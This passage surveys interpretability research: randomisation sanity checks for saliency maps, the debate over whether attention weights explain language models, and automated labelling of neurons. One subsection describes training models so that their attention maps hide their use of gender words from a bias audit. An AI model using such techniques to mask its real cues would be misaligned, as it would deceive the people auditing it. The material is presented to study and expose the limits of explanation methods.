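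The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM adds up the activation maps from the last layer of filters, weighting each by how strongly the class score depends on it, which produces a coarse blob. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. In the weight test, their maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed but still covered most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have found them convincing.

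Integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input had mixed results. In the weight test, a bird remained visible in their maps after several steps, and the measures that ignore signs remained high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, traced the bird-like structure in such maps to the multiplication, which copies the input's shapes into the map. Without it, the SSIM score was about half as high. They also found that integrated gradients for text changed under randomisation with or without the multiplication, so results for images need not hold for other kinds of data.

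Adebayo and colleagues compared all the methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Its output looked strikingly like some of the heatmaps, and the methods that resembled it most, guided backpropagation and its variants, were the least sensitive to randomisation. A network with a single 3-by-3 filter shows one reason why heatmaps pick out edges. In that network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine neurons around it are active. The pattern of active neurons is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the heatmap whether or not the network has learned anything.

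Their most worrying example was a network they trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. They found its guided backpropagation map "virtually indistinguishable" from the map for a network with random weights. Either map could look reasonable to a doctor, because the bones are where evidence of age should be.

Some of these results are weakened by a bug, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were randomised. In their own runs, the guided backpropagation map stayed identical when they randomised the last layer, but the claim that it never changes was wrong. This fits what Nie and colleagues saw in VGG-16, where a random network's map kept every detail of the photograph and the trained network's map lost the background. The bug may also have affected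 the X-ray comparison, which randomised every layer.

### Why the last layers drop out

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity to later layers in several other methods that modify backpropagation. One is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and works backwards, dividing it among the neurons that contributed to it. A popular version counts only positive contributions.

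They proved that this version gradually loses information about which class it started from. Suppose each layer turns a pair of relevance scores (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). An explanation of class A starts from (1, 0) and an explanation of class B from (0, 1). After three layers they are (14, 13) and (13, 14). Since a heatmap shows only relative sizes, the two explanations now look almost the same, and more layers would make them even more similar. On VGG-16, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were practically identical.

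Of the modified methods they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided this problem, because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other at every layer. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT failed too. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason, which Nie and colleagues described, but it also discards negative values.

Sixt and colleagues also considered why so few people had noticed the fault. When a heatmap looks unreasonable, people can easily blame the network. The standard image collections show one object per picture, so a map that always marks the object rarely looks wrong. In some applications, the fault may do little harm. For instance, a scan for Alzheimer's disease contains little evidence for any competing diagnosis.

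Ignoring the final step would matter a great deal for the wolf classifier, because its reliance on snow lay entirely in that step, which Ribeiro and colleagues trained. A tool that ignores it would produce nearly the same map for this classifier as for a sound one that used the same activations.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a single explanation for guided backpropagation, LRP and two related methods. They define alignment as the cosine of the angle between the map and the input, so it is 1 when the map is a scaled copy of the input. All four methods filter out negative terms, which raises alignment at one layer. Under simplifying assumptions, Zheng, Sang and Xu prove that raising alignment at one layer also raises it at the layer below. Randomizing the upper layers' weights doesn't interrupt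 this process, so the map hardly changes.

Their account predicts that some changes to the top layers should alter the maps, whereas the proof about LRP implies that none should. Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in one layer, and the maps lost much of their content. They conclude that the maps show which parts of the input the network still uses after its filtering, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores of importance for a class.

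This suggests other uses for the maps. Zheng and colleagues compared maps from successive layers to find where a network went wrong. In one example, the network labelled a picture of a magnifying glass "tub", and the maps increasingly featured a drain from layer to layer. They also fed maps back into a classifier as if they were photographs. When the classifier's decision changed a lot, its original answer was more likely to be wrong.

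### Are the tests fair?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) mainly objects that the choice of task distorts the results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a good map for a trained network will highlight it, and a map for a random network may well do the same. The maps would then be similar even if the method were perfect.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso from the first and a baboon from the second, and the correct label always came from the first group. The guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both the espresso and the baboon for a random network. The plain gradient did the same, and they conclude that these tests give no reason to prefer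 the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

Their examples show that guided backpropagation can depend on training. But a method that shows which parts of the image the network hasn't filtered out would also pass this test, because a network whose task doesn't require the baboon can learn to filter it out early. The task doesn't test whether the map changes with the class or with the last layer alone, and guided backpropagation fails those tests.

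*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to the similarity measures these checks use. SSIM depends on how much two maps vary together, so a method that returned new random noise every time would score almost perfectly on the check. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be partly why they pass.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, nothing above them can respond to it, so it should stay dark in the map. Large activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of neurons has activations ten times as large as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more under random weights is at most about 3%. When the researchers randomised a layer in a network with skip connections,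 which carry numbers past a layer unchanged, the class scores stayed highly correlated with the original ones.

Their most important evidence for guided backpropagation comes from a different kind of test, run on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred the 30 regions that each map rated highest and measured how much the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, so by this measure the clean map was more faithful.

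Some of these objections are stronger than others. Noise lowers SSIM, so it can explain why a noisy method passes but not why guided backpropagation fails. The point about lower layers explains some similarity after randomisation, but not the near-identical maps for different classes that Nie and colleagues found in a trained network with nothing randomised. Blurring the object in a picture that contains one object will worsen almost any classifier's performance, so a map that traces the object should do well on the blurring test whether or not it reflects the class. Sixt and colleagues cite a stricter test that removes the highlighted pixels and then retrains the network. Guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both did worse than a random baseline on that test.

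The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism than Adebayo and colleagues made. Guided backpropagation maps contain information about a trained network, mainly about what its early and middle layers pass on. They are a poor guide to why the network scored one class above another, which is what a reader of a heatmap usually wants to know. Binder and colleagues accept the weight test as a yes-or-no check of whether a map depends on the weights at all, and object only to using it to rank the methods that pass.

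### Heatmaps in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use heatmaps, and some now feed them into other procedures. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lists uses such as correcting image models that rely on spurious cues and locating the parts of a language model that perform a particular task. It points out that a faulty map would both mislead a viewer and damage the procedure built on it.

Several recent papers run the weight test on their own maps, with varying results. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) does so because its maps can look like the output of an edge detector. With fully random weights, the regions its method selected overlapped with the originals by only about 4%. In *FedXCrop* (2026), which detects crop disease from photographs, the Grad-CAM maps had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the originals after the final classifier was randomised. The correlation was still 0.75 for SmoothGrad,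 which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image to get a cleaner map. The paper therefore warns readers about SmoothGrad's better score for pointing at diseased spots. Judged only on looks and pointing accuracy, SmoothGrad might have seemed the better tool.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between a steering network's maps before and after randomising every weight, and concludes that the maps depend substantially on training. They probably do, but the randomised network retains nothing it learned, so a correlation that high means that much of the map comes from the image and the network's design.

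The result of a randomisation test can still depend on the measure used. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a medical imaging paper, the model's built-in maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, while the overlap between their most important tenth of regions was 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values have a high cosine similarity almost regardless of what they highlight. *LAYER* (2025), which traces low back pain to layers of tissue in medical images, relies on a drop in the average size of its saliency scores after randomisation. This is weak evidence, since random weights could shrink every score without changing the pattern.

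Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet are now standard examples of failure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for reporting heatmap results, lists both as failing the weight test. It treats passing the weight and label tests as necessary for any method presented as an explanation of a network, but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still give users none of the information they need.

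## Attention maps read as explanations

Attention is a step in most modern language models that computes a new list of numbers for a token as a weighted average of other tokens' lists. Many researchers have read the weights as a record of what the model relied on. An attention map plots these weights, which the network uses in its computation, whereas guided backpropagation gets its clean outlines by altering the gradient. Researchers disagree about whether the weights explain the model's decisions.

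### A weighted average that anyone can plot

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention to improve translation. Earlier networks squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, and they did badly on long sentences. The new network kept a separate list hⱼ for each source word j. Before producing each word of the translation, it gave every source word a score. A formula called softmax then raised e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divided by the total, which produced positive weights αⱼ that sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network chose its next word with the help of the weighted sum

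c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ.

For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75, a large improvement.

The weights also made good figures. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted them as a grid, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. Where "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", the bright squares matched each French word to its English counterpart despite the reversed word order. The researchers printed four grids, three of them for randomly chosen sentences of moderate length, and reported that the alignments "agree well with our intuition".

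The network already computes the weights, so researchers can produce these figures with little extra work. The weights sum to 1, so they look like shares of credit, and the largest often fall on words that a person would have picked. Later models also produce many maps to choose from. BERT, a heavily studied language model, has 12 layers with 12 attention units, or heads, in each, so one sentence yields 144 maps.

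Even in translation, attention did not always match intuition. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention with the alignments from a standard word-alignment program and found that the two could differ. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) shows a sentence in which the attention weights for "will" and "come" fall on words other than the ones these two translate.

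### Other weights, same answer

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested attention on film reviews, tweets, news stories, hospital discharge summaries, questions about short texts, and pairs of sentences that might contradict each other. Their main model was a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions. For each word, it produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that reflects both the word and those around it. Attention averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

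They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average agreement across the datasets ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 with deletion. On film reviews, τ was 0.37 for the gradient, so the rankings agreed on roughly two-thirds of pairs, where chance would give half.

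"Attention is not Explanation" also tested what happens when the attention weights change and everything else stays fixed. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted the word "waste", and the model put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the weights among the words 100 times changed that probability by a median of 0.006. A second test searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. For this review, it shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was" without affecting the prediction. Such substitutes existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was the diabetes dataset, where patients' records contain a few decisive words and shuffling the weights changed the predictions considerably.

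Shuffling the attention weights can leave a BiLSTM's output nearly unchanged because the network mixes information between words before applying attention. If every hidden state were the same list h, the weighted average would be h whatever the weights were. A real BiLSTM's hidden states differ, but the one at "waste" may still describe much of the sentence. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

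In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied an easier test to attention by checking only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and reran the final layer. In models that weighted the sentences of a document, removing the highest-weighted sentence usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class.

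They next removed items in order of attention weight until the prediction changed, then did the same in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

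Nobody knows the true importance of a word, so none of these comparisons can measure attention against it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites later work that found little correlation among a range of importance measures, so a low correlation with one of them is weak evidence against attention. However, Jain and Wallace found that on nearly all their datasets, the gradient and deletion measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either. Serrano and Smith's result is harder to dismiss because they counted actual changes in the model's decisions.

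### "Attention is not not explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected the argument from substitute weights. The network learned its attention weights together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace changed the weights independently of those layers. They chose new weights separately for each text, with no guarantee that any single model would produce them all. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the model reduces each review to one number, so more than one set of weights would probably give that number.

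Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. If either of two patches of snow is enough for a model to answer "wolf", a map that highlights only one patch is incomplete, but a map that highlights the other doesn't refute it. Attention may likewise provide *an* explanation without it being the only one. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this possibility, but thought a model should then highlight all the plausible explanations.

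Wiegreffe and Pinter tested where attention was needed by freezing the attention weights so that every word counted equally. On two news datasets, this barely lowered F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1 (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934). They dropped both datasets, noting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes dataset, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the model from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, this alone changed the attention weights a lot, which makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found there less striking. It also means that two equally good models could give a doctor different explanations.

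Wiegreffe and Pinter built a fairer adversary by training a complete model, with one set of parameters for all texts, to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention as far from the original's as possible. They measured the distance with a statistic that has a maximum of 0.69. On long film reviews, the adversary reached an average distance of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original's 0.902. On the diabetes task, it reached a distance of 0.646, but its F1 fell to 0.690. Attention was therefore easy to change without losing accuracy in some tasks but not in all, and they concluded that the earlier method had exaggerated the effect.

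They then used the attention weights from these models in a simple network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should improve the network's predictions.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
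| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were more useful than those the simple network learned for itself, and on three of the four datasets the adversary's were much worse, so ordinary attention isn't arbitrary. But this test measures whether the weights mark words that are informative about the task, not how the original model used them. Words highlighted by a person might also have helped the simple network. The adversary classified long reviews well with weights that were of little use to another network.

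The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that their own adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention, but they defended its use for plausible explanations and partial insight into the model. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, an original model and an adversary that reach the same answer through different computations could each have a faithful map, so comparing the two maps can't show whether either is faithful. Retraining an adversary also tests a different claim from swapping attention weights inside a fixed model. If the swap doesn't change the prediction, the model didn't need that particular emphasis on "waste" to call the review negative, even though the hidden state at "waste" supplied most of the average.

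### Models with innocent-looking attention

Researchers have used attention to check models for bias. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how a dishonest developer could pass such a check. They chose forbidden words, such as "he" and "Ms.", and added a penalty of −λ log(1 − m) to the training loss, where m is the share of attention on those words and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero when the words get no attention and rises steeply as m approaches 1. It discourages attention to the words, but the model can still use them to make predictions.

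One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a useful cue. An ordinary BiLSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gender words and was 96.4% accurate. When training penalised attention to those words, it fell below 0.01%, and accuracy was 96.7%. A model trained on biographies without gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model must still have been using gender words.

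The information took different routes in different networks. In a BiLSTM, it had already spread to the hidden states of neighbouring words. Pruthi and colleagues trained a BiLSTM with the penalty on a task where pronouns alone determined the label. When they then set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero, the network still got over 99% of cases right. A simpler network that didn't mix information between words made the numbers representing pronouns much larger to compensate for their tiny attention weights. When the researchers set those weights to zero, its accuracy fell to about 50%, or chance.

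Three graduate students judged 50 examples from each of three versions of the surgeon model. They said gender had influenced 66% of the predictions from the version with ordinary attention and none from the penalised version. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, giving the ordinary version 3.00 out of 4 and the penalised version 2.67. The third version, an adversarial model like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, also hid the gender words but scored only 1.00, because its highlights mostly fell on a single uninformative word. The penalised version's attention map was deceptive but plausible because it still highlighted sensible words such as "medicine".

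Three participants are very few, though they agreed almost perfectly. The penalty also reduced the two smaller networks' accuracy on film reviews with an unrelated sentence added, when it pushed attention off the review. The experiments don't show that attention maps obscure a model's cues without such a penalty. They do show that an auditor can't conclude from low attention to a word that the model doesn't use it.

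### A weight is not a contribution

The enlarged pronouns point to a more basic problem with attention maps, which show the weight on each token but not the vector that the weight multiplies. Modern models transform each token's list of numbers into a value vector f(xⱼ), then add up the terms αⱼf(xⱼ), where αⱼ is the attention weight on token j. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. The first contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. The second contributes more than twice as much, although the map makes the first look nine times as important.

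Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of the weighted vector αⱼf(xⱼ) in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives high weights to the separator, a marker at the end of each passage, although changing these weights hardly affected its predictions. They found that the separator's value vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were higher (rank correlation −0.69), so it contributed little. For ordinary words, weight and vector length were almost unrelated (−0.06). BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, a pattern that did not appear in the weights.

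In a German-to-English translation model, the same correction produced more accurate word alignments than the attention weights did. The better measure made the attention map both more plausible and more faithful, at least for this task. A vector's length doesn't fully measure its influence, since two long vectors can cancel each other out and later layers may not use the result.

### Why so much weight goes to empty tokens

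The separator in BERT is an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines sinks this way. It reports that in Llama and other widely used language models, the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

One explanation for attention sinks is that softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to add. The head can still produce an output close to zero by putting nearly all the weight on a token with a very short value vector, which becomes the sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a sink is necessary for one simple task, in which the network must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token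 and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer network gave the ordinary tokens noticeable weight before the trigger, it could output zero only by shrinking their value vectors to almost nothing, which would leave it nothing to average at the trigger. An accurate one-layer network must therefore put almost all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. For deeper networks, the proof guarantees a sink only in at least one layer at some position. A variant of attention whose weights need not sum to 1 solves the task without a sink.

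Ran-Milo points to heads in real models that behave this way. One in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise puts its attention on the first token. Another, in Llama 2-7B, is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

A sink can still affect the output by keeping weight away from other tokens. In the example above, if the first token's weight is set to zero and the second token keeps its weight of 0.1, the output loses only the first token's contribution of 0.09. But if the second token's weight is rescaled to 1, as in Serrano and Smith's procedure, its contribution rises from 0.20 to 2. Someone who reads the first token's weight of 0.9 as "the model relied on this word" has misunderstood the token's role, and whether a deletion test corrects the mistake depends on whether the test redistributes the freed weight.

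### Testing the effect on people and on models

*Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested whether attention maps would help people even if they were faithful. In the study, 180 people with no background in machine learning were divided into nine groups to study a classifier of bird photographs. One group saw no explanations, five saw heatmaps, and the other three saw explanations based on concepts or on contrasts with other answers. The groups then predicted when the classifier would be right or wrong. None of the heatmap groups differed significantly from the group without explanations. On a scale from 0 to 9, the heatmap groups rated the usefulness of their explanations between 1.5 and 2.1, while the groups given other explanations rated theirs between 6.1 and 7.4.

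Despite its title, the study tested "attention" maps produced by LIME, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation and two similar tools, not attention weights. The image network it used had no attention mechanism of the kind this debate concerns. The study is evidence that some popular heatmaps neither helped nor impressed lay people on this task, but it does not show how people respond to attention over words.

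Some researchers think that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a language model carry information forward through a text. If attention to these tokens matters, increasing it should help the model. Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, using four models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a constant to these tokens' attention scores in every layer and head before the softmax. At the highest setting, attention to the tokens rose by 16% to 24%. Two models showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at longer ones. The largest model, from the Llama family, got worse, but that result is based on only two runs.

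They conclude that average attention describes what a model does without controlling it. The evidence only partly supports this. They confirmed the attention increase at a distance of five tokens, but not at 40 to 90 tokens, where some of the null results matter most. Pushing all the heads in the same direction could also hide an effect in a few of them.

A second experiment, in which the models had to recall a name from earlier in the text, provides even weaker evidence. The model whose attention faded less with distance also did better, scoring 84% against 58.5% at 80 tokens, as one would expect if attention mattered. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless say that the comparison between the two models went against what one would predict from attention. Both models improved at longer distances while average attention fell, which fits their conclusion better, but the spacing between the competing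 names also changed.

### What attention patterns are still good for

*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) reports that attention maps remain a common debugging aid. They accurately show how a head divided its weight among positions, and comparing them across many texts can reveal regularities. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites a study in which attention matched grammatical relations best in a language model's middle layers. But *LLMs Explain't* (2026) warns of a "visualization fallacy", in which maps show plausible linguistic structure even though the underlying computation is not about relations between words.

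In the earlier results, attention tracked importance better when the network had not mixed the words beforehand and when a few words determined the answer, which suggests that maps deserve more trust in those cases. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a study of several language tasks that found the weights interpretable only when they were essential to the prediction and did not merely gate a single input.

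Some tools compute explanations partly from attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers to try to undo the mixing of information between tokens. If a token gives a second token a weight of 0.5, and the second gave a third a weight of 0.8 in the layer below, rollout assigns the third a weight of 0.4 along that path. Mondal and Jagtap report that rollout and a related method, attention flow, correlate better with the model's predictions than raw weights do. But rollout still leaves out the lengths of the value vectors. In image models, it can also highlight both dogs in a photograph when the user wants to know why the network named one of them, a fault it shares with guided backpropagation.

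Other tools multiply each weight by its gradient, so a large weight counts for little if changing it would not affect the answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) finds that such combinations generally do better than attention alone. Serrano and Smith similarly found that ranking by weight times gradient often needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

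Researchers can also use an attention map to decide what to test. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a shift from looking at heads to changing them and observing the effect. For instance, after seeing the map of the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, researchers could switch that head off and check whether the model's predictions after apostrophes get worse.

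## Short written labels for neurons and features

A heatmap or an attention map describes how a network handled one input. A written label such as "legal words" is a broader claim, that a neuron responds to a certain kind of input wherever it occurs. Researchers label both neurons and features, which are directions in activation space that they take to represent one concept. A two-word label is very easy to read, but it can fit every example a researcher looks at and still describe the neuron or feature badly.

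### What the strongest examples leave out

To label a neuron, researchers usually run many texts or images through the network, find the inputs that activate the neuron most, and name what they have in common. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), perhaps the most common check is to show people inputs that strongly activate the neuron and ask whether the label fits them.

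Suppose a neuron's 20 strongest tokens are all legal words, such as "plaintiff" and "statute". The label "legal words" fits every one of them. But across the whole text the neuron fires on 200 tokens, only 60 of them legal, and the text contains 150 legal tokens. Two numbers describe how good the label is:

- Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%.
- Precision is the share of legal tokens that fire the neuron: 60 ÷ 150 = 40%.

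Neither problem is visible in the top 20, because they include only a tenth of the firings and can't include any of the 90 legal tokens that don't activate the neuron.

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model write labels for more than 500 features, using either only the text that activated each feature most strongly or a wider range of examples. The labels based on the strongest examples were more concise and specific, but they were worse at identifying text that activated the feature weakly. Sampling evenly across the whole range of activation strengths sometimes produced labels too broad to be informative.

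Checking a label only against examples that strongly activate the neuron also rewards overly broad labels, because it measures recall and ignores precision. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on pictures of dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" is the right label, but "animal" also fits every picture that activates the neuron, so both get a perfect score.

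### One neuron, several meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that a neuron's label can depend on which texts the researcher uses. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at neurons in its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to descriptions of dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940, and in a collection of novels, to descriptions of people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear and convincing label.

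To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators judge each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen. Each set contained a neuron's strongest examples, the strongest examples for a random direction in activation space, or random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% |
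| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns in the examples that activated neurons most strongly were mostly real, since random sentences rarely showed any. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. On average, each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from one cluster and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the top sentences come from a different cluster in each dataset. Finally, some annotators saw patterns more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 in 25 sets.

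Some associations held across datasets. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs. So BERT has directions with a more general meaning, but a list of top examples is a poor way to find them.

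### Explain, simulate, score

People can't label hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work with GPT-4 and applied it to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. Their method has three steps:

1. Explain. GPT-4 receives the excerpts that activate the neuron most, with the activation at each token, and writes a short label.
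2. Simulate. GPT-4 receives the label and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token.
3. Score. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect label scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

This improved on judging labels by eye, because a label that merely sounds right gets no credit unless it helps predict the neuron's activations. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Over 1,000 reached 0.8, but OpenAI considered most of the neurons they described not very interesting. The average score was 0.16 in a sample of 400 neurons that Chen (2026) examined in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*.

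OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring labels might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, since they are "simply describing a correlation". In its example, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases, because the method doesn't measure how the neuron's activation affects the rest of the network.

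The choice of test excerpts can also hide a label's errors. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes scores that each rest on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five drawn at random. It gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what this label predicts is wrong. But if one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

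The "legal words" label would benefit in the same way. Five random excerpts of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens. The label is wrong about 230 tokens in the whole text (140 firings on other words and 90 legal words with no firing), so if the text is a million tokens long, the chance that the random excerpts include any of them is at most about 7%. The score tests prediction, but half of the text it uses comes from the examples that made the label look good.

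### Testing the best labels

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8. To look for false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron fired. To look for misses, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

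Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50, so even the best labels were wrong about a third of the time when they predicted firing, and they missed half of the firings. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "color-related words" did not fire on "magenta" but fired in a sentence about someone opening a bakery. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had claimed only that these labels account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Within this group, labels with higher automated scores did not have better F1 scores (correlation −0.1), but the automated scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in such a narrow range.

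They also tested whether the model used these neurons as their labels suggested. Given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, comparing numbers, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities.

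No single neuron changed the model's answer in this way, so the researchers swapped groups of neurons. On most tasks, groups chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as random groups of the same size, though the labels did better than chance for number neurons. Groups chosen by measuring which neurons fired on the relevant words had a much larger effect on every task. If neurons were simply the wrong unit to study, direct measurement should not have worked much better than chance either, so the labels must have lost or distorted information about which neurons mattered.

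Leavitt and Morcos describe a similar result for a well-known neuron that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. Removing it had little effect on the network's ability to detect sentiment. They caution that other neurons may perform the same function, so a neuron can contribute to a behaviour even if removing it changes little.

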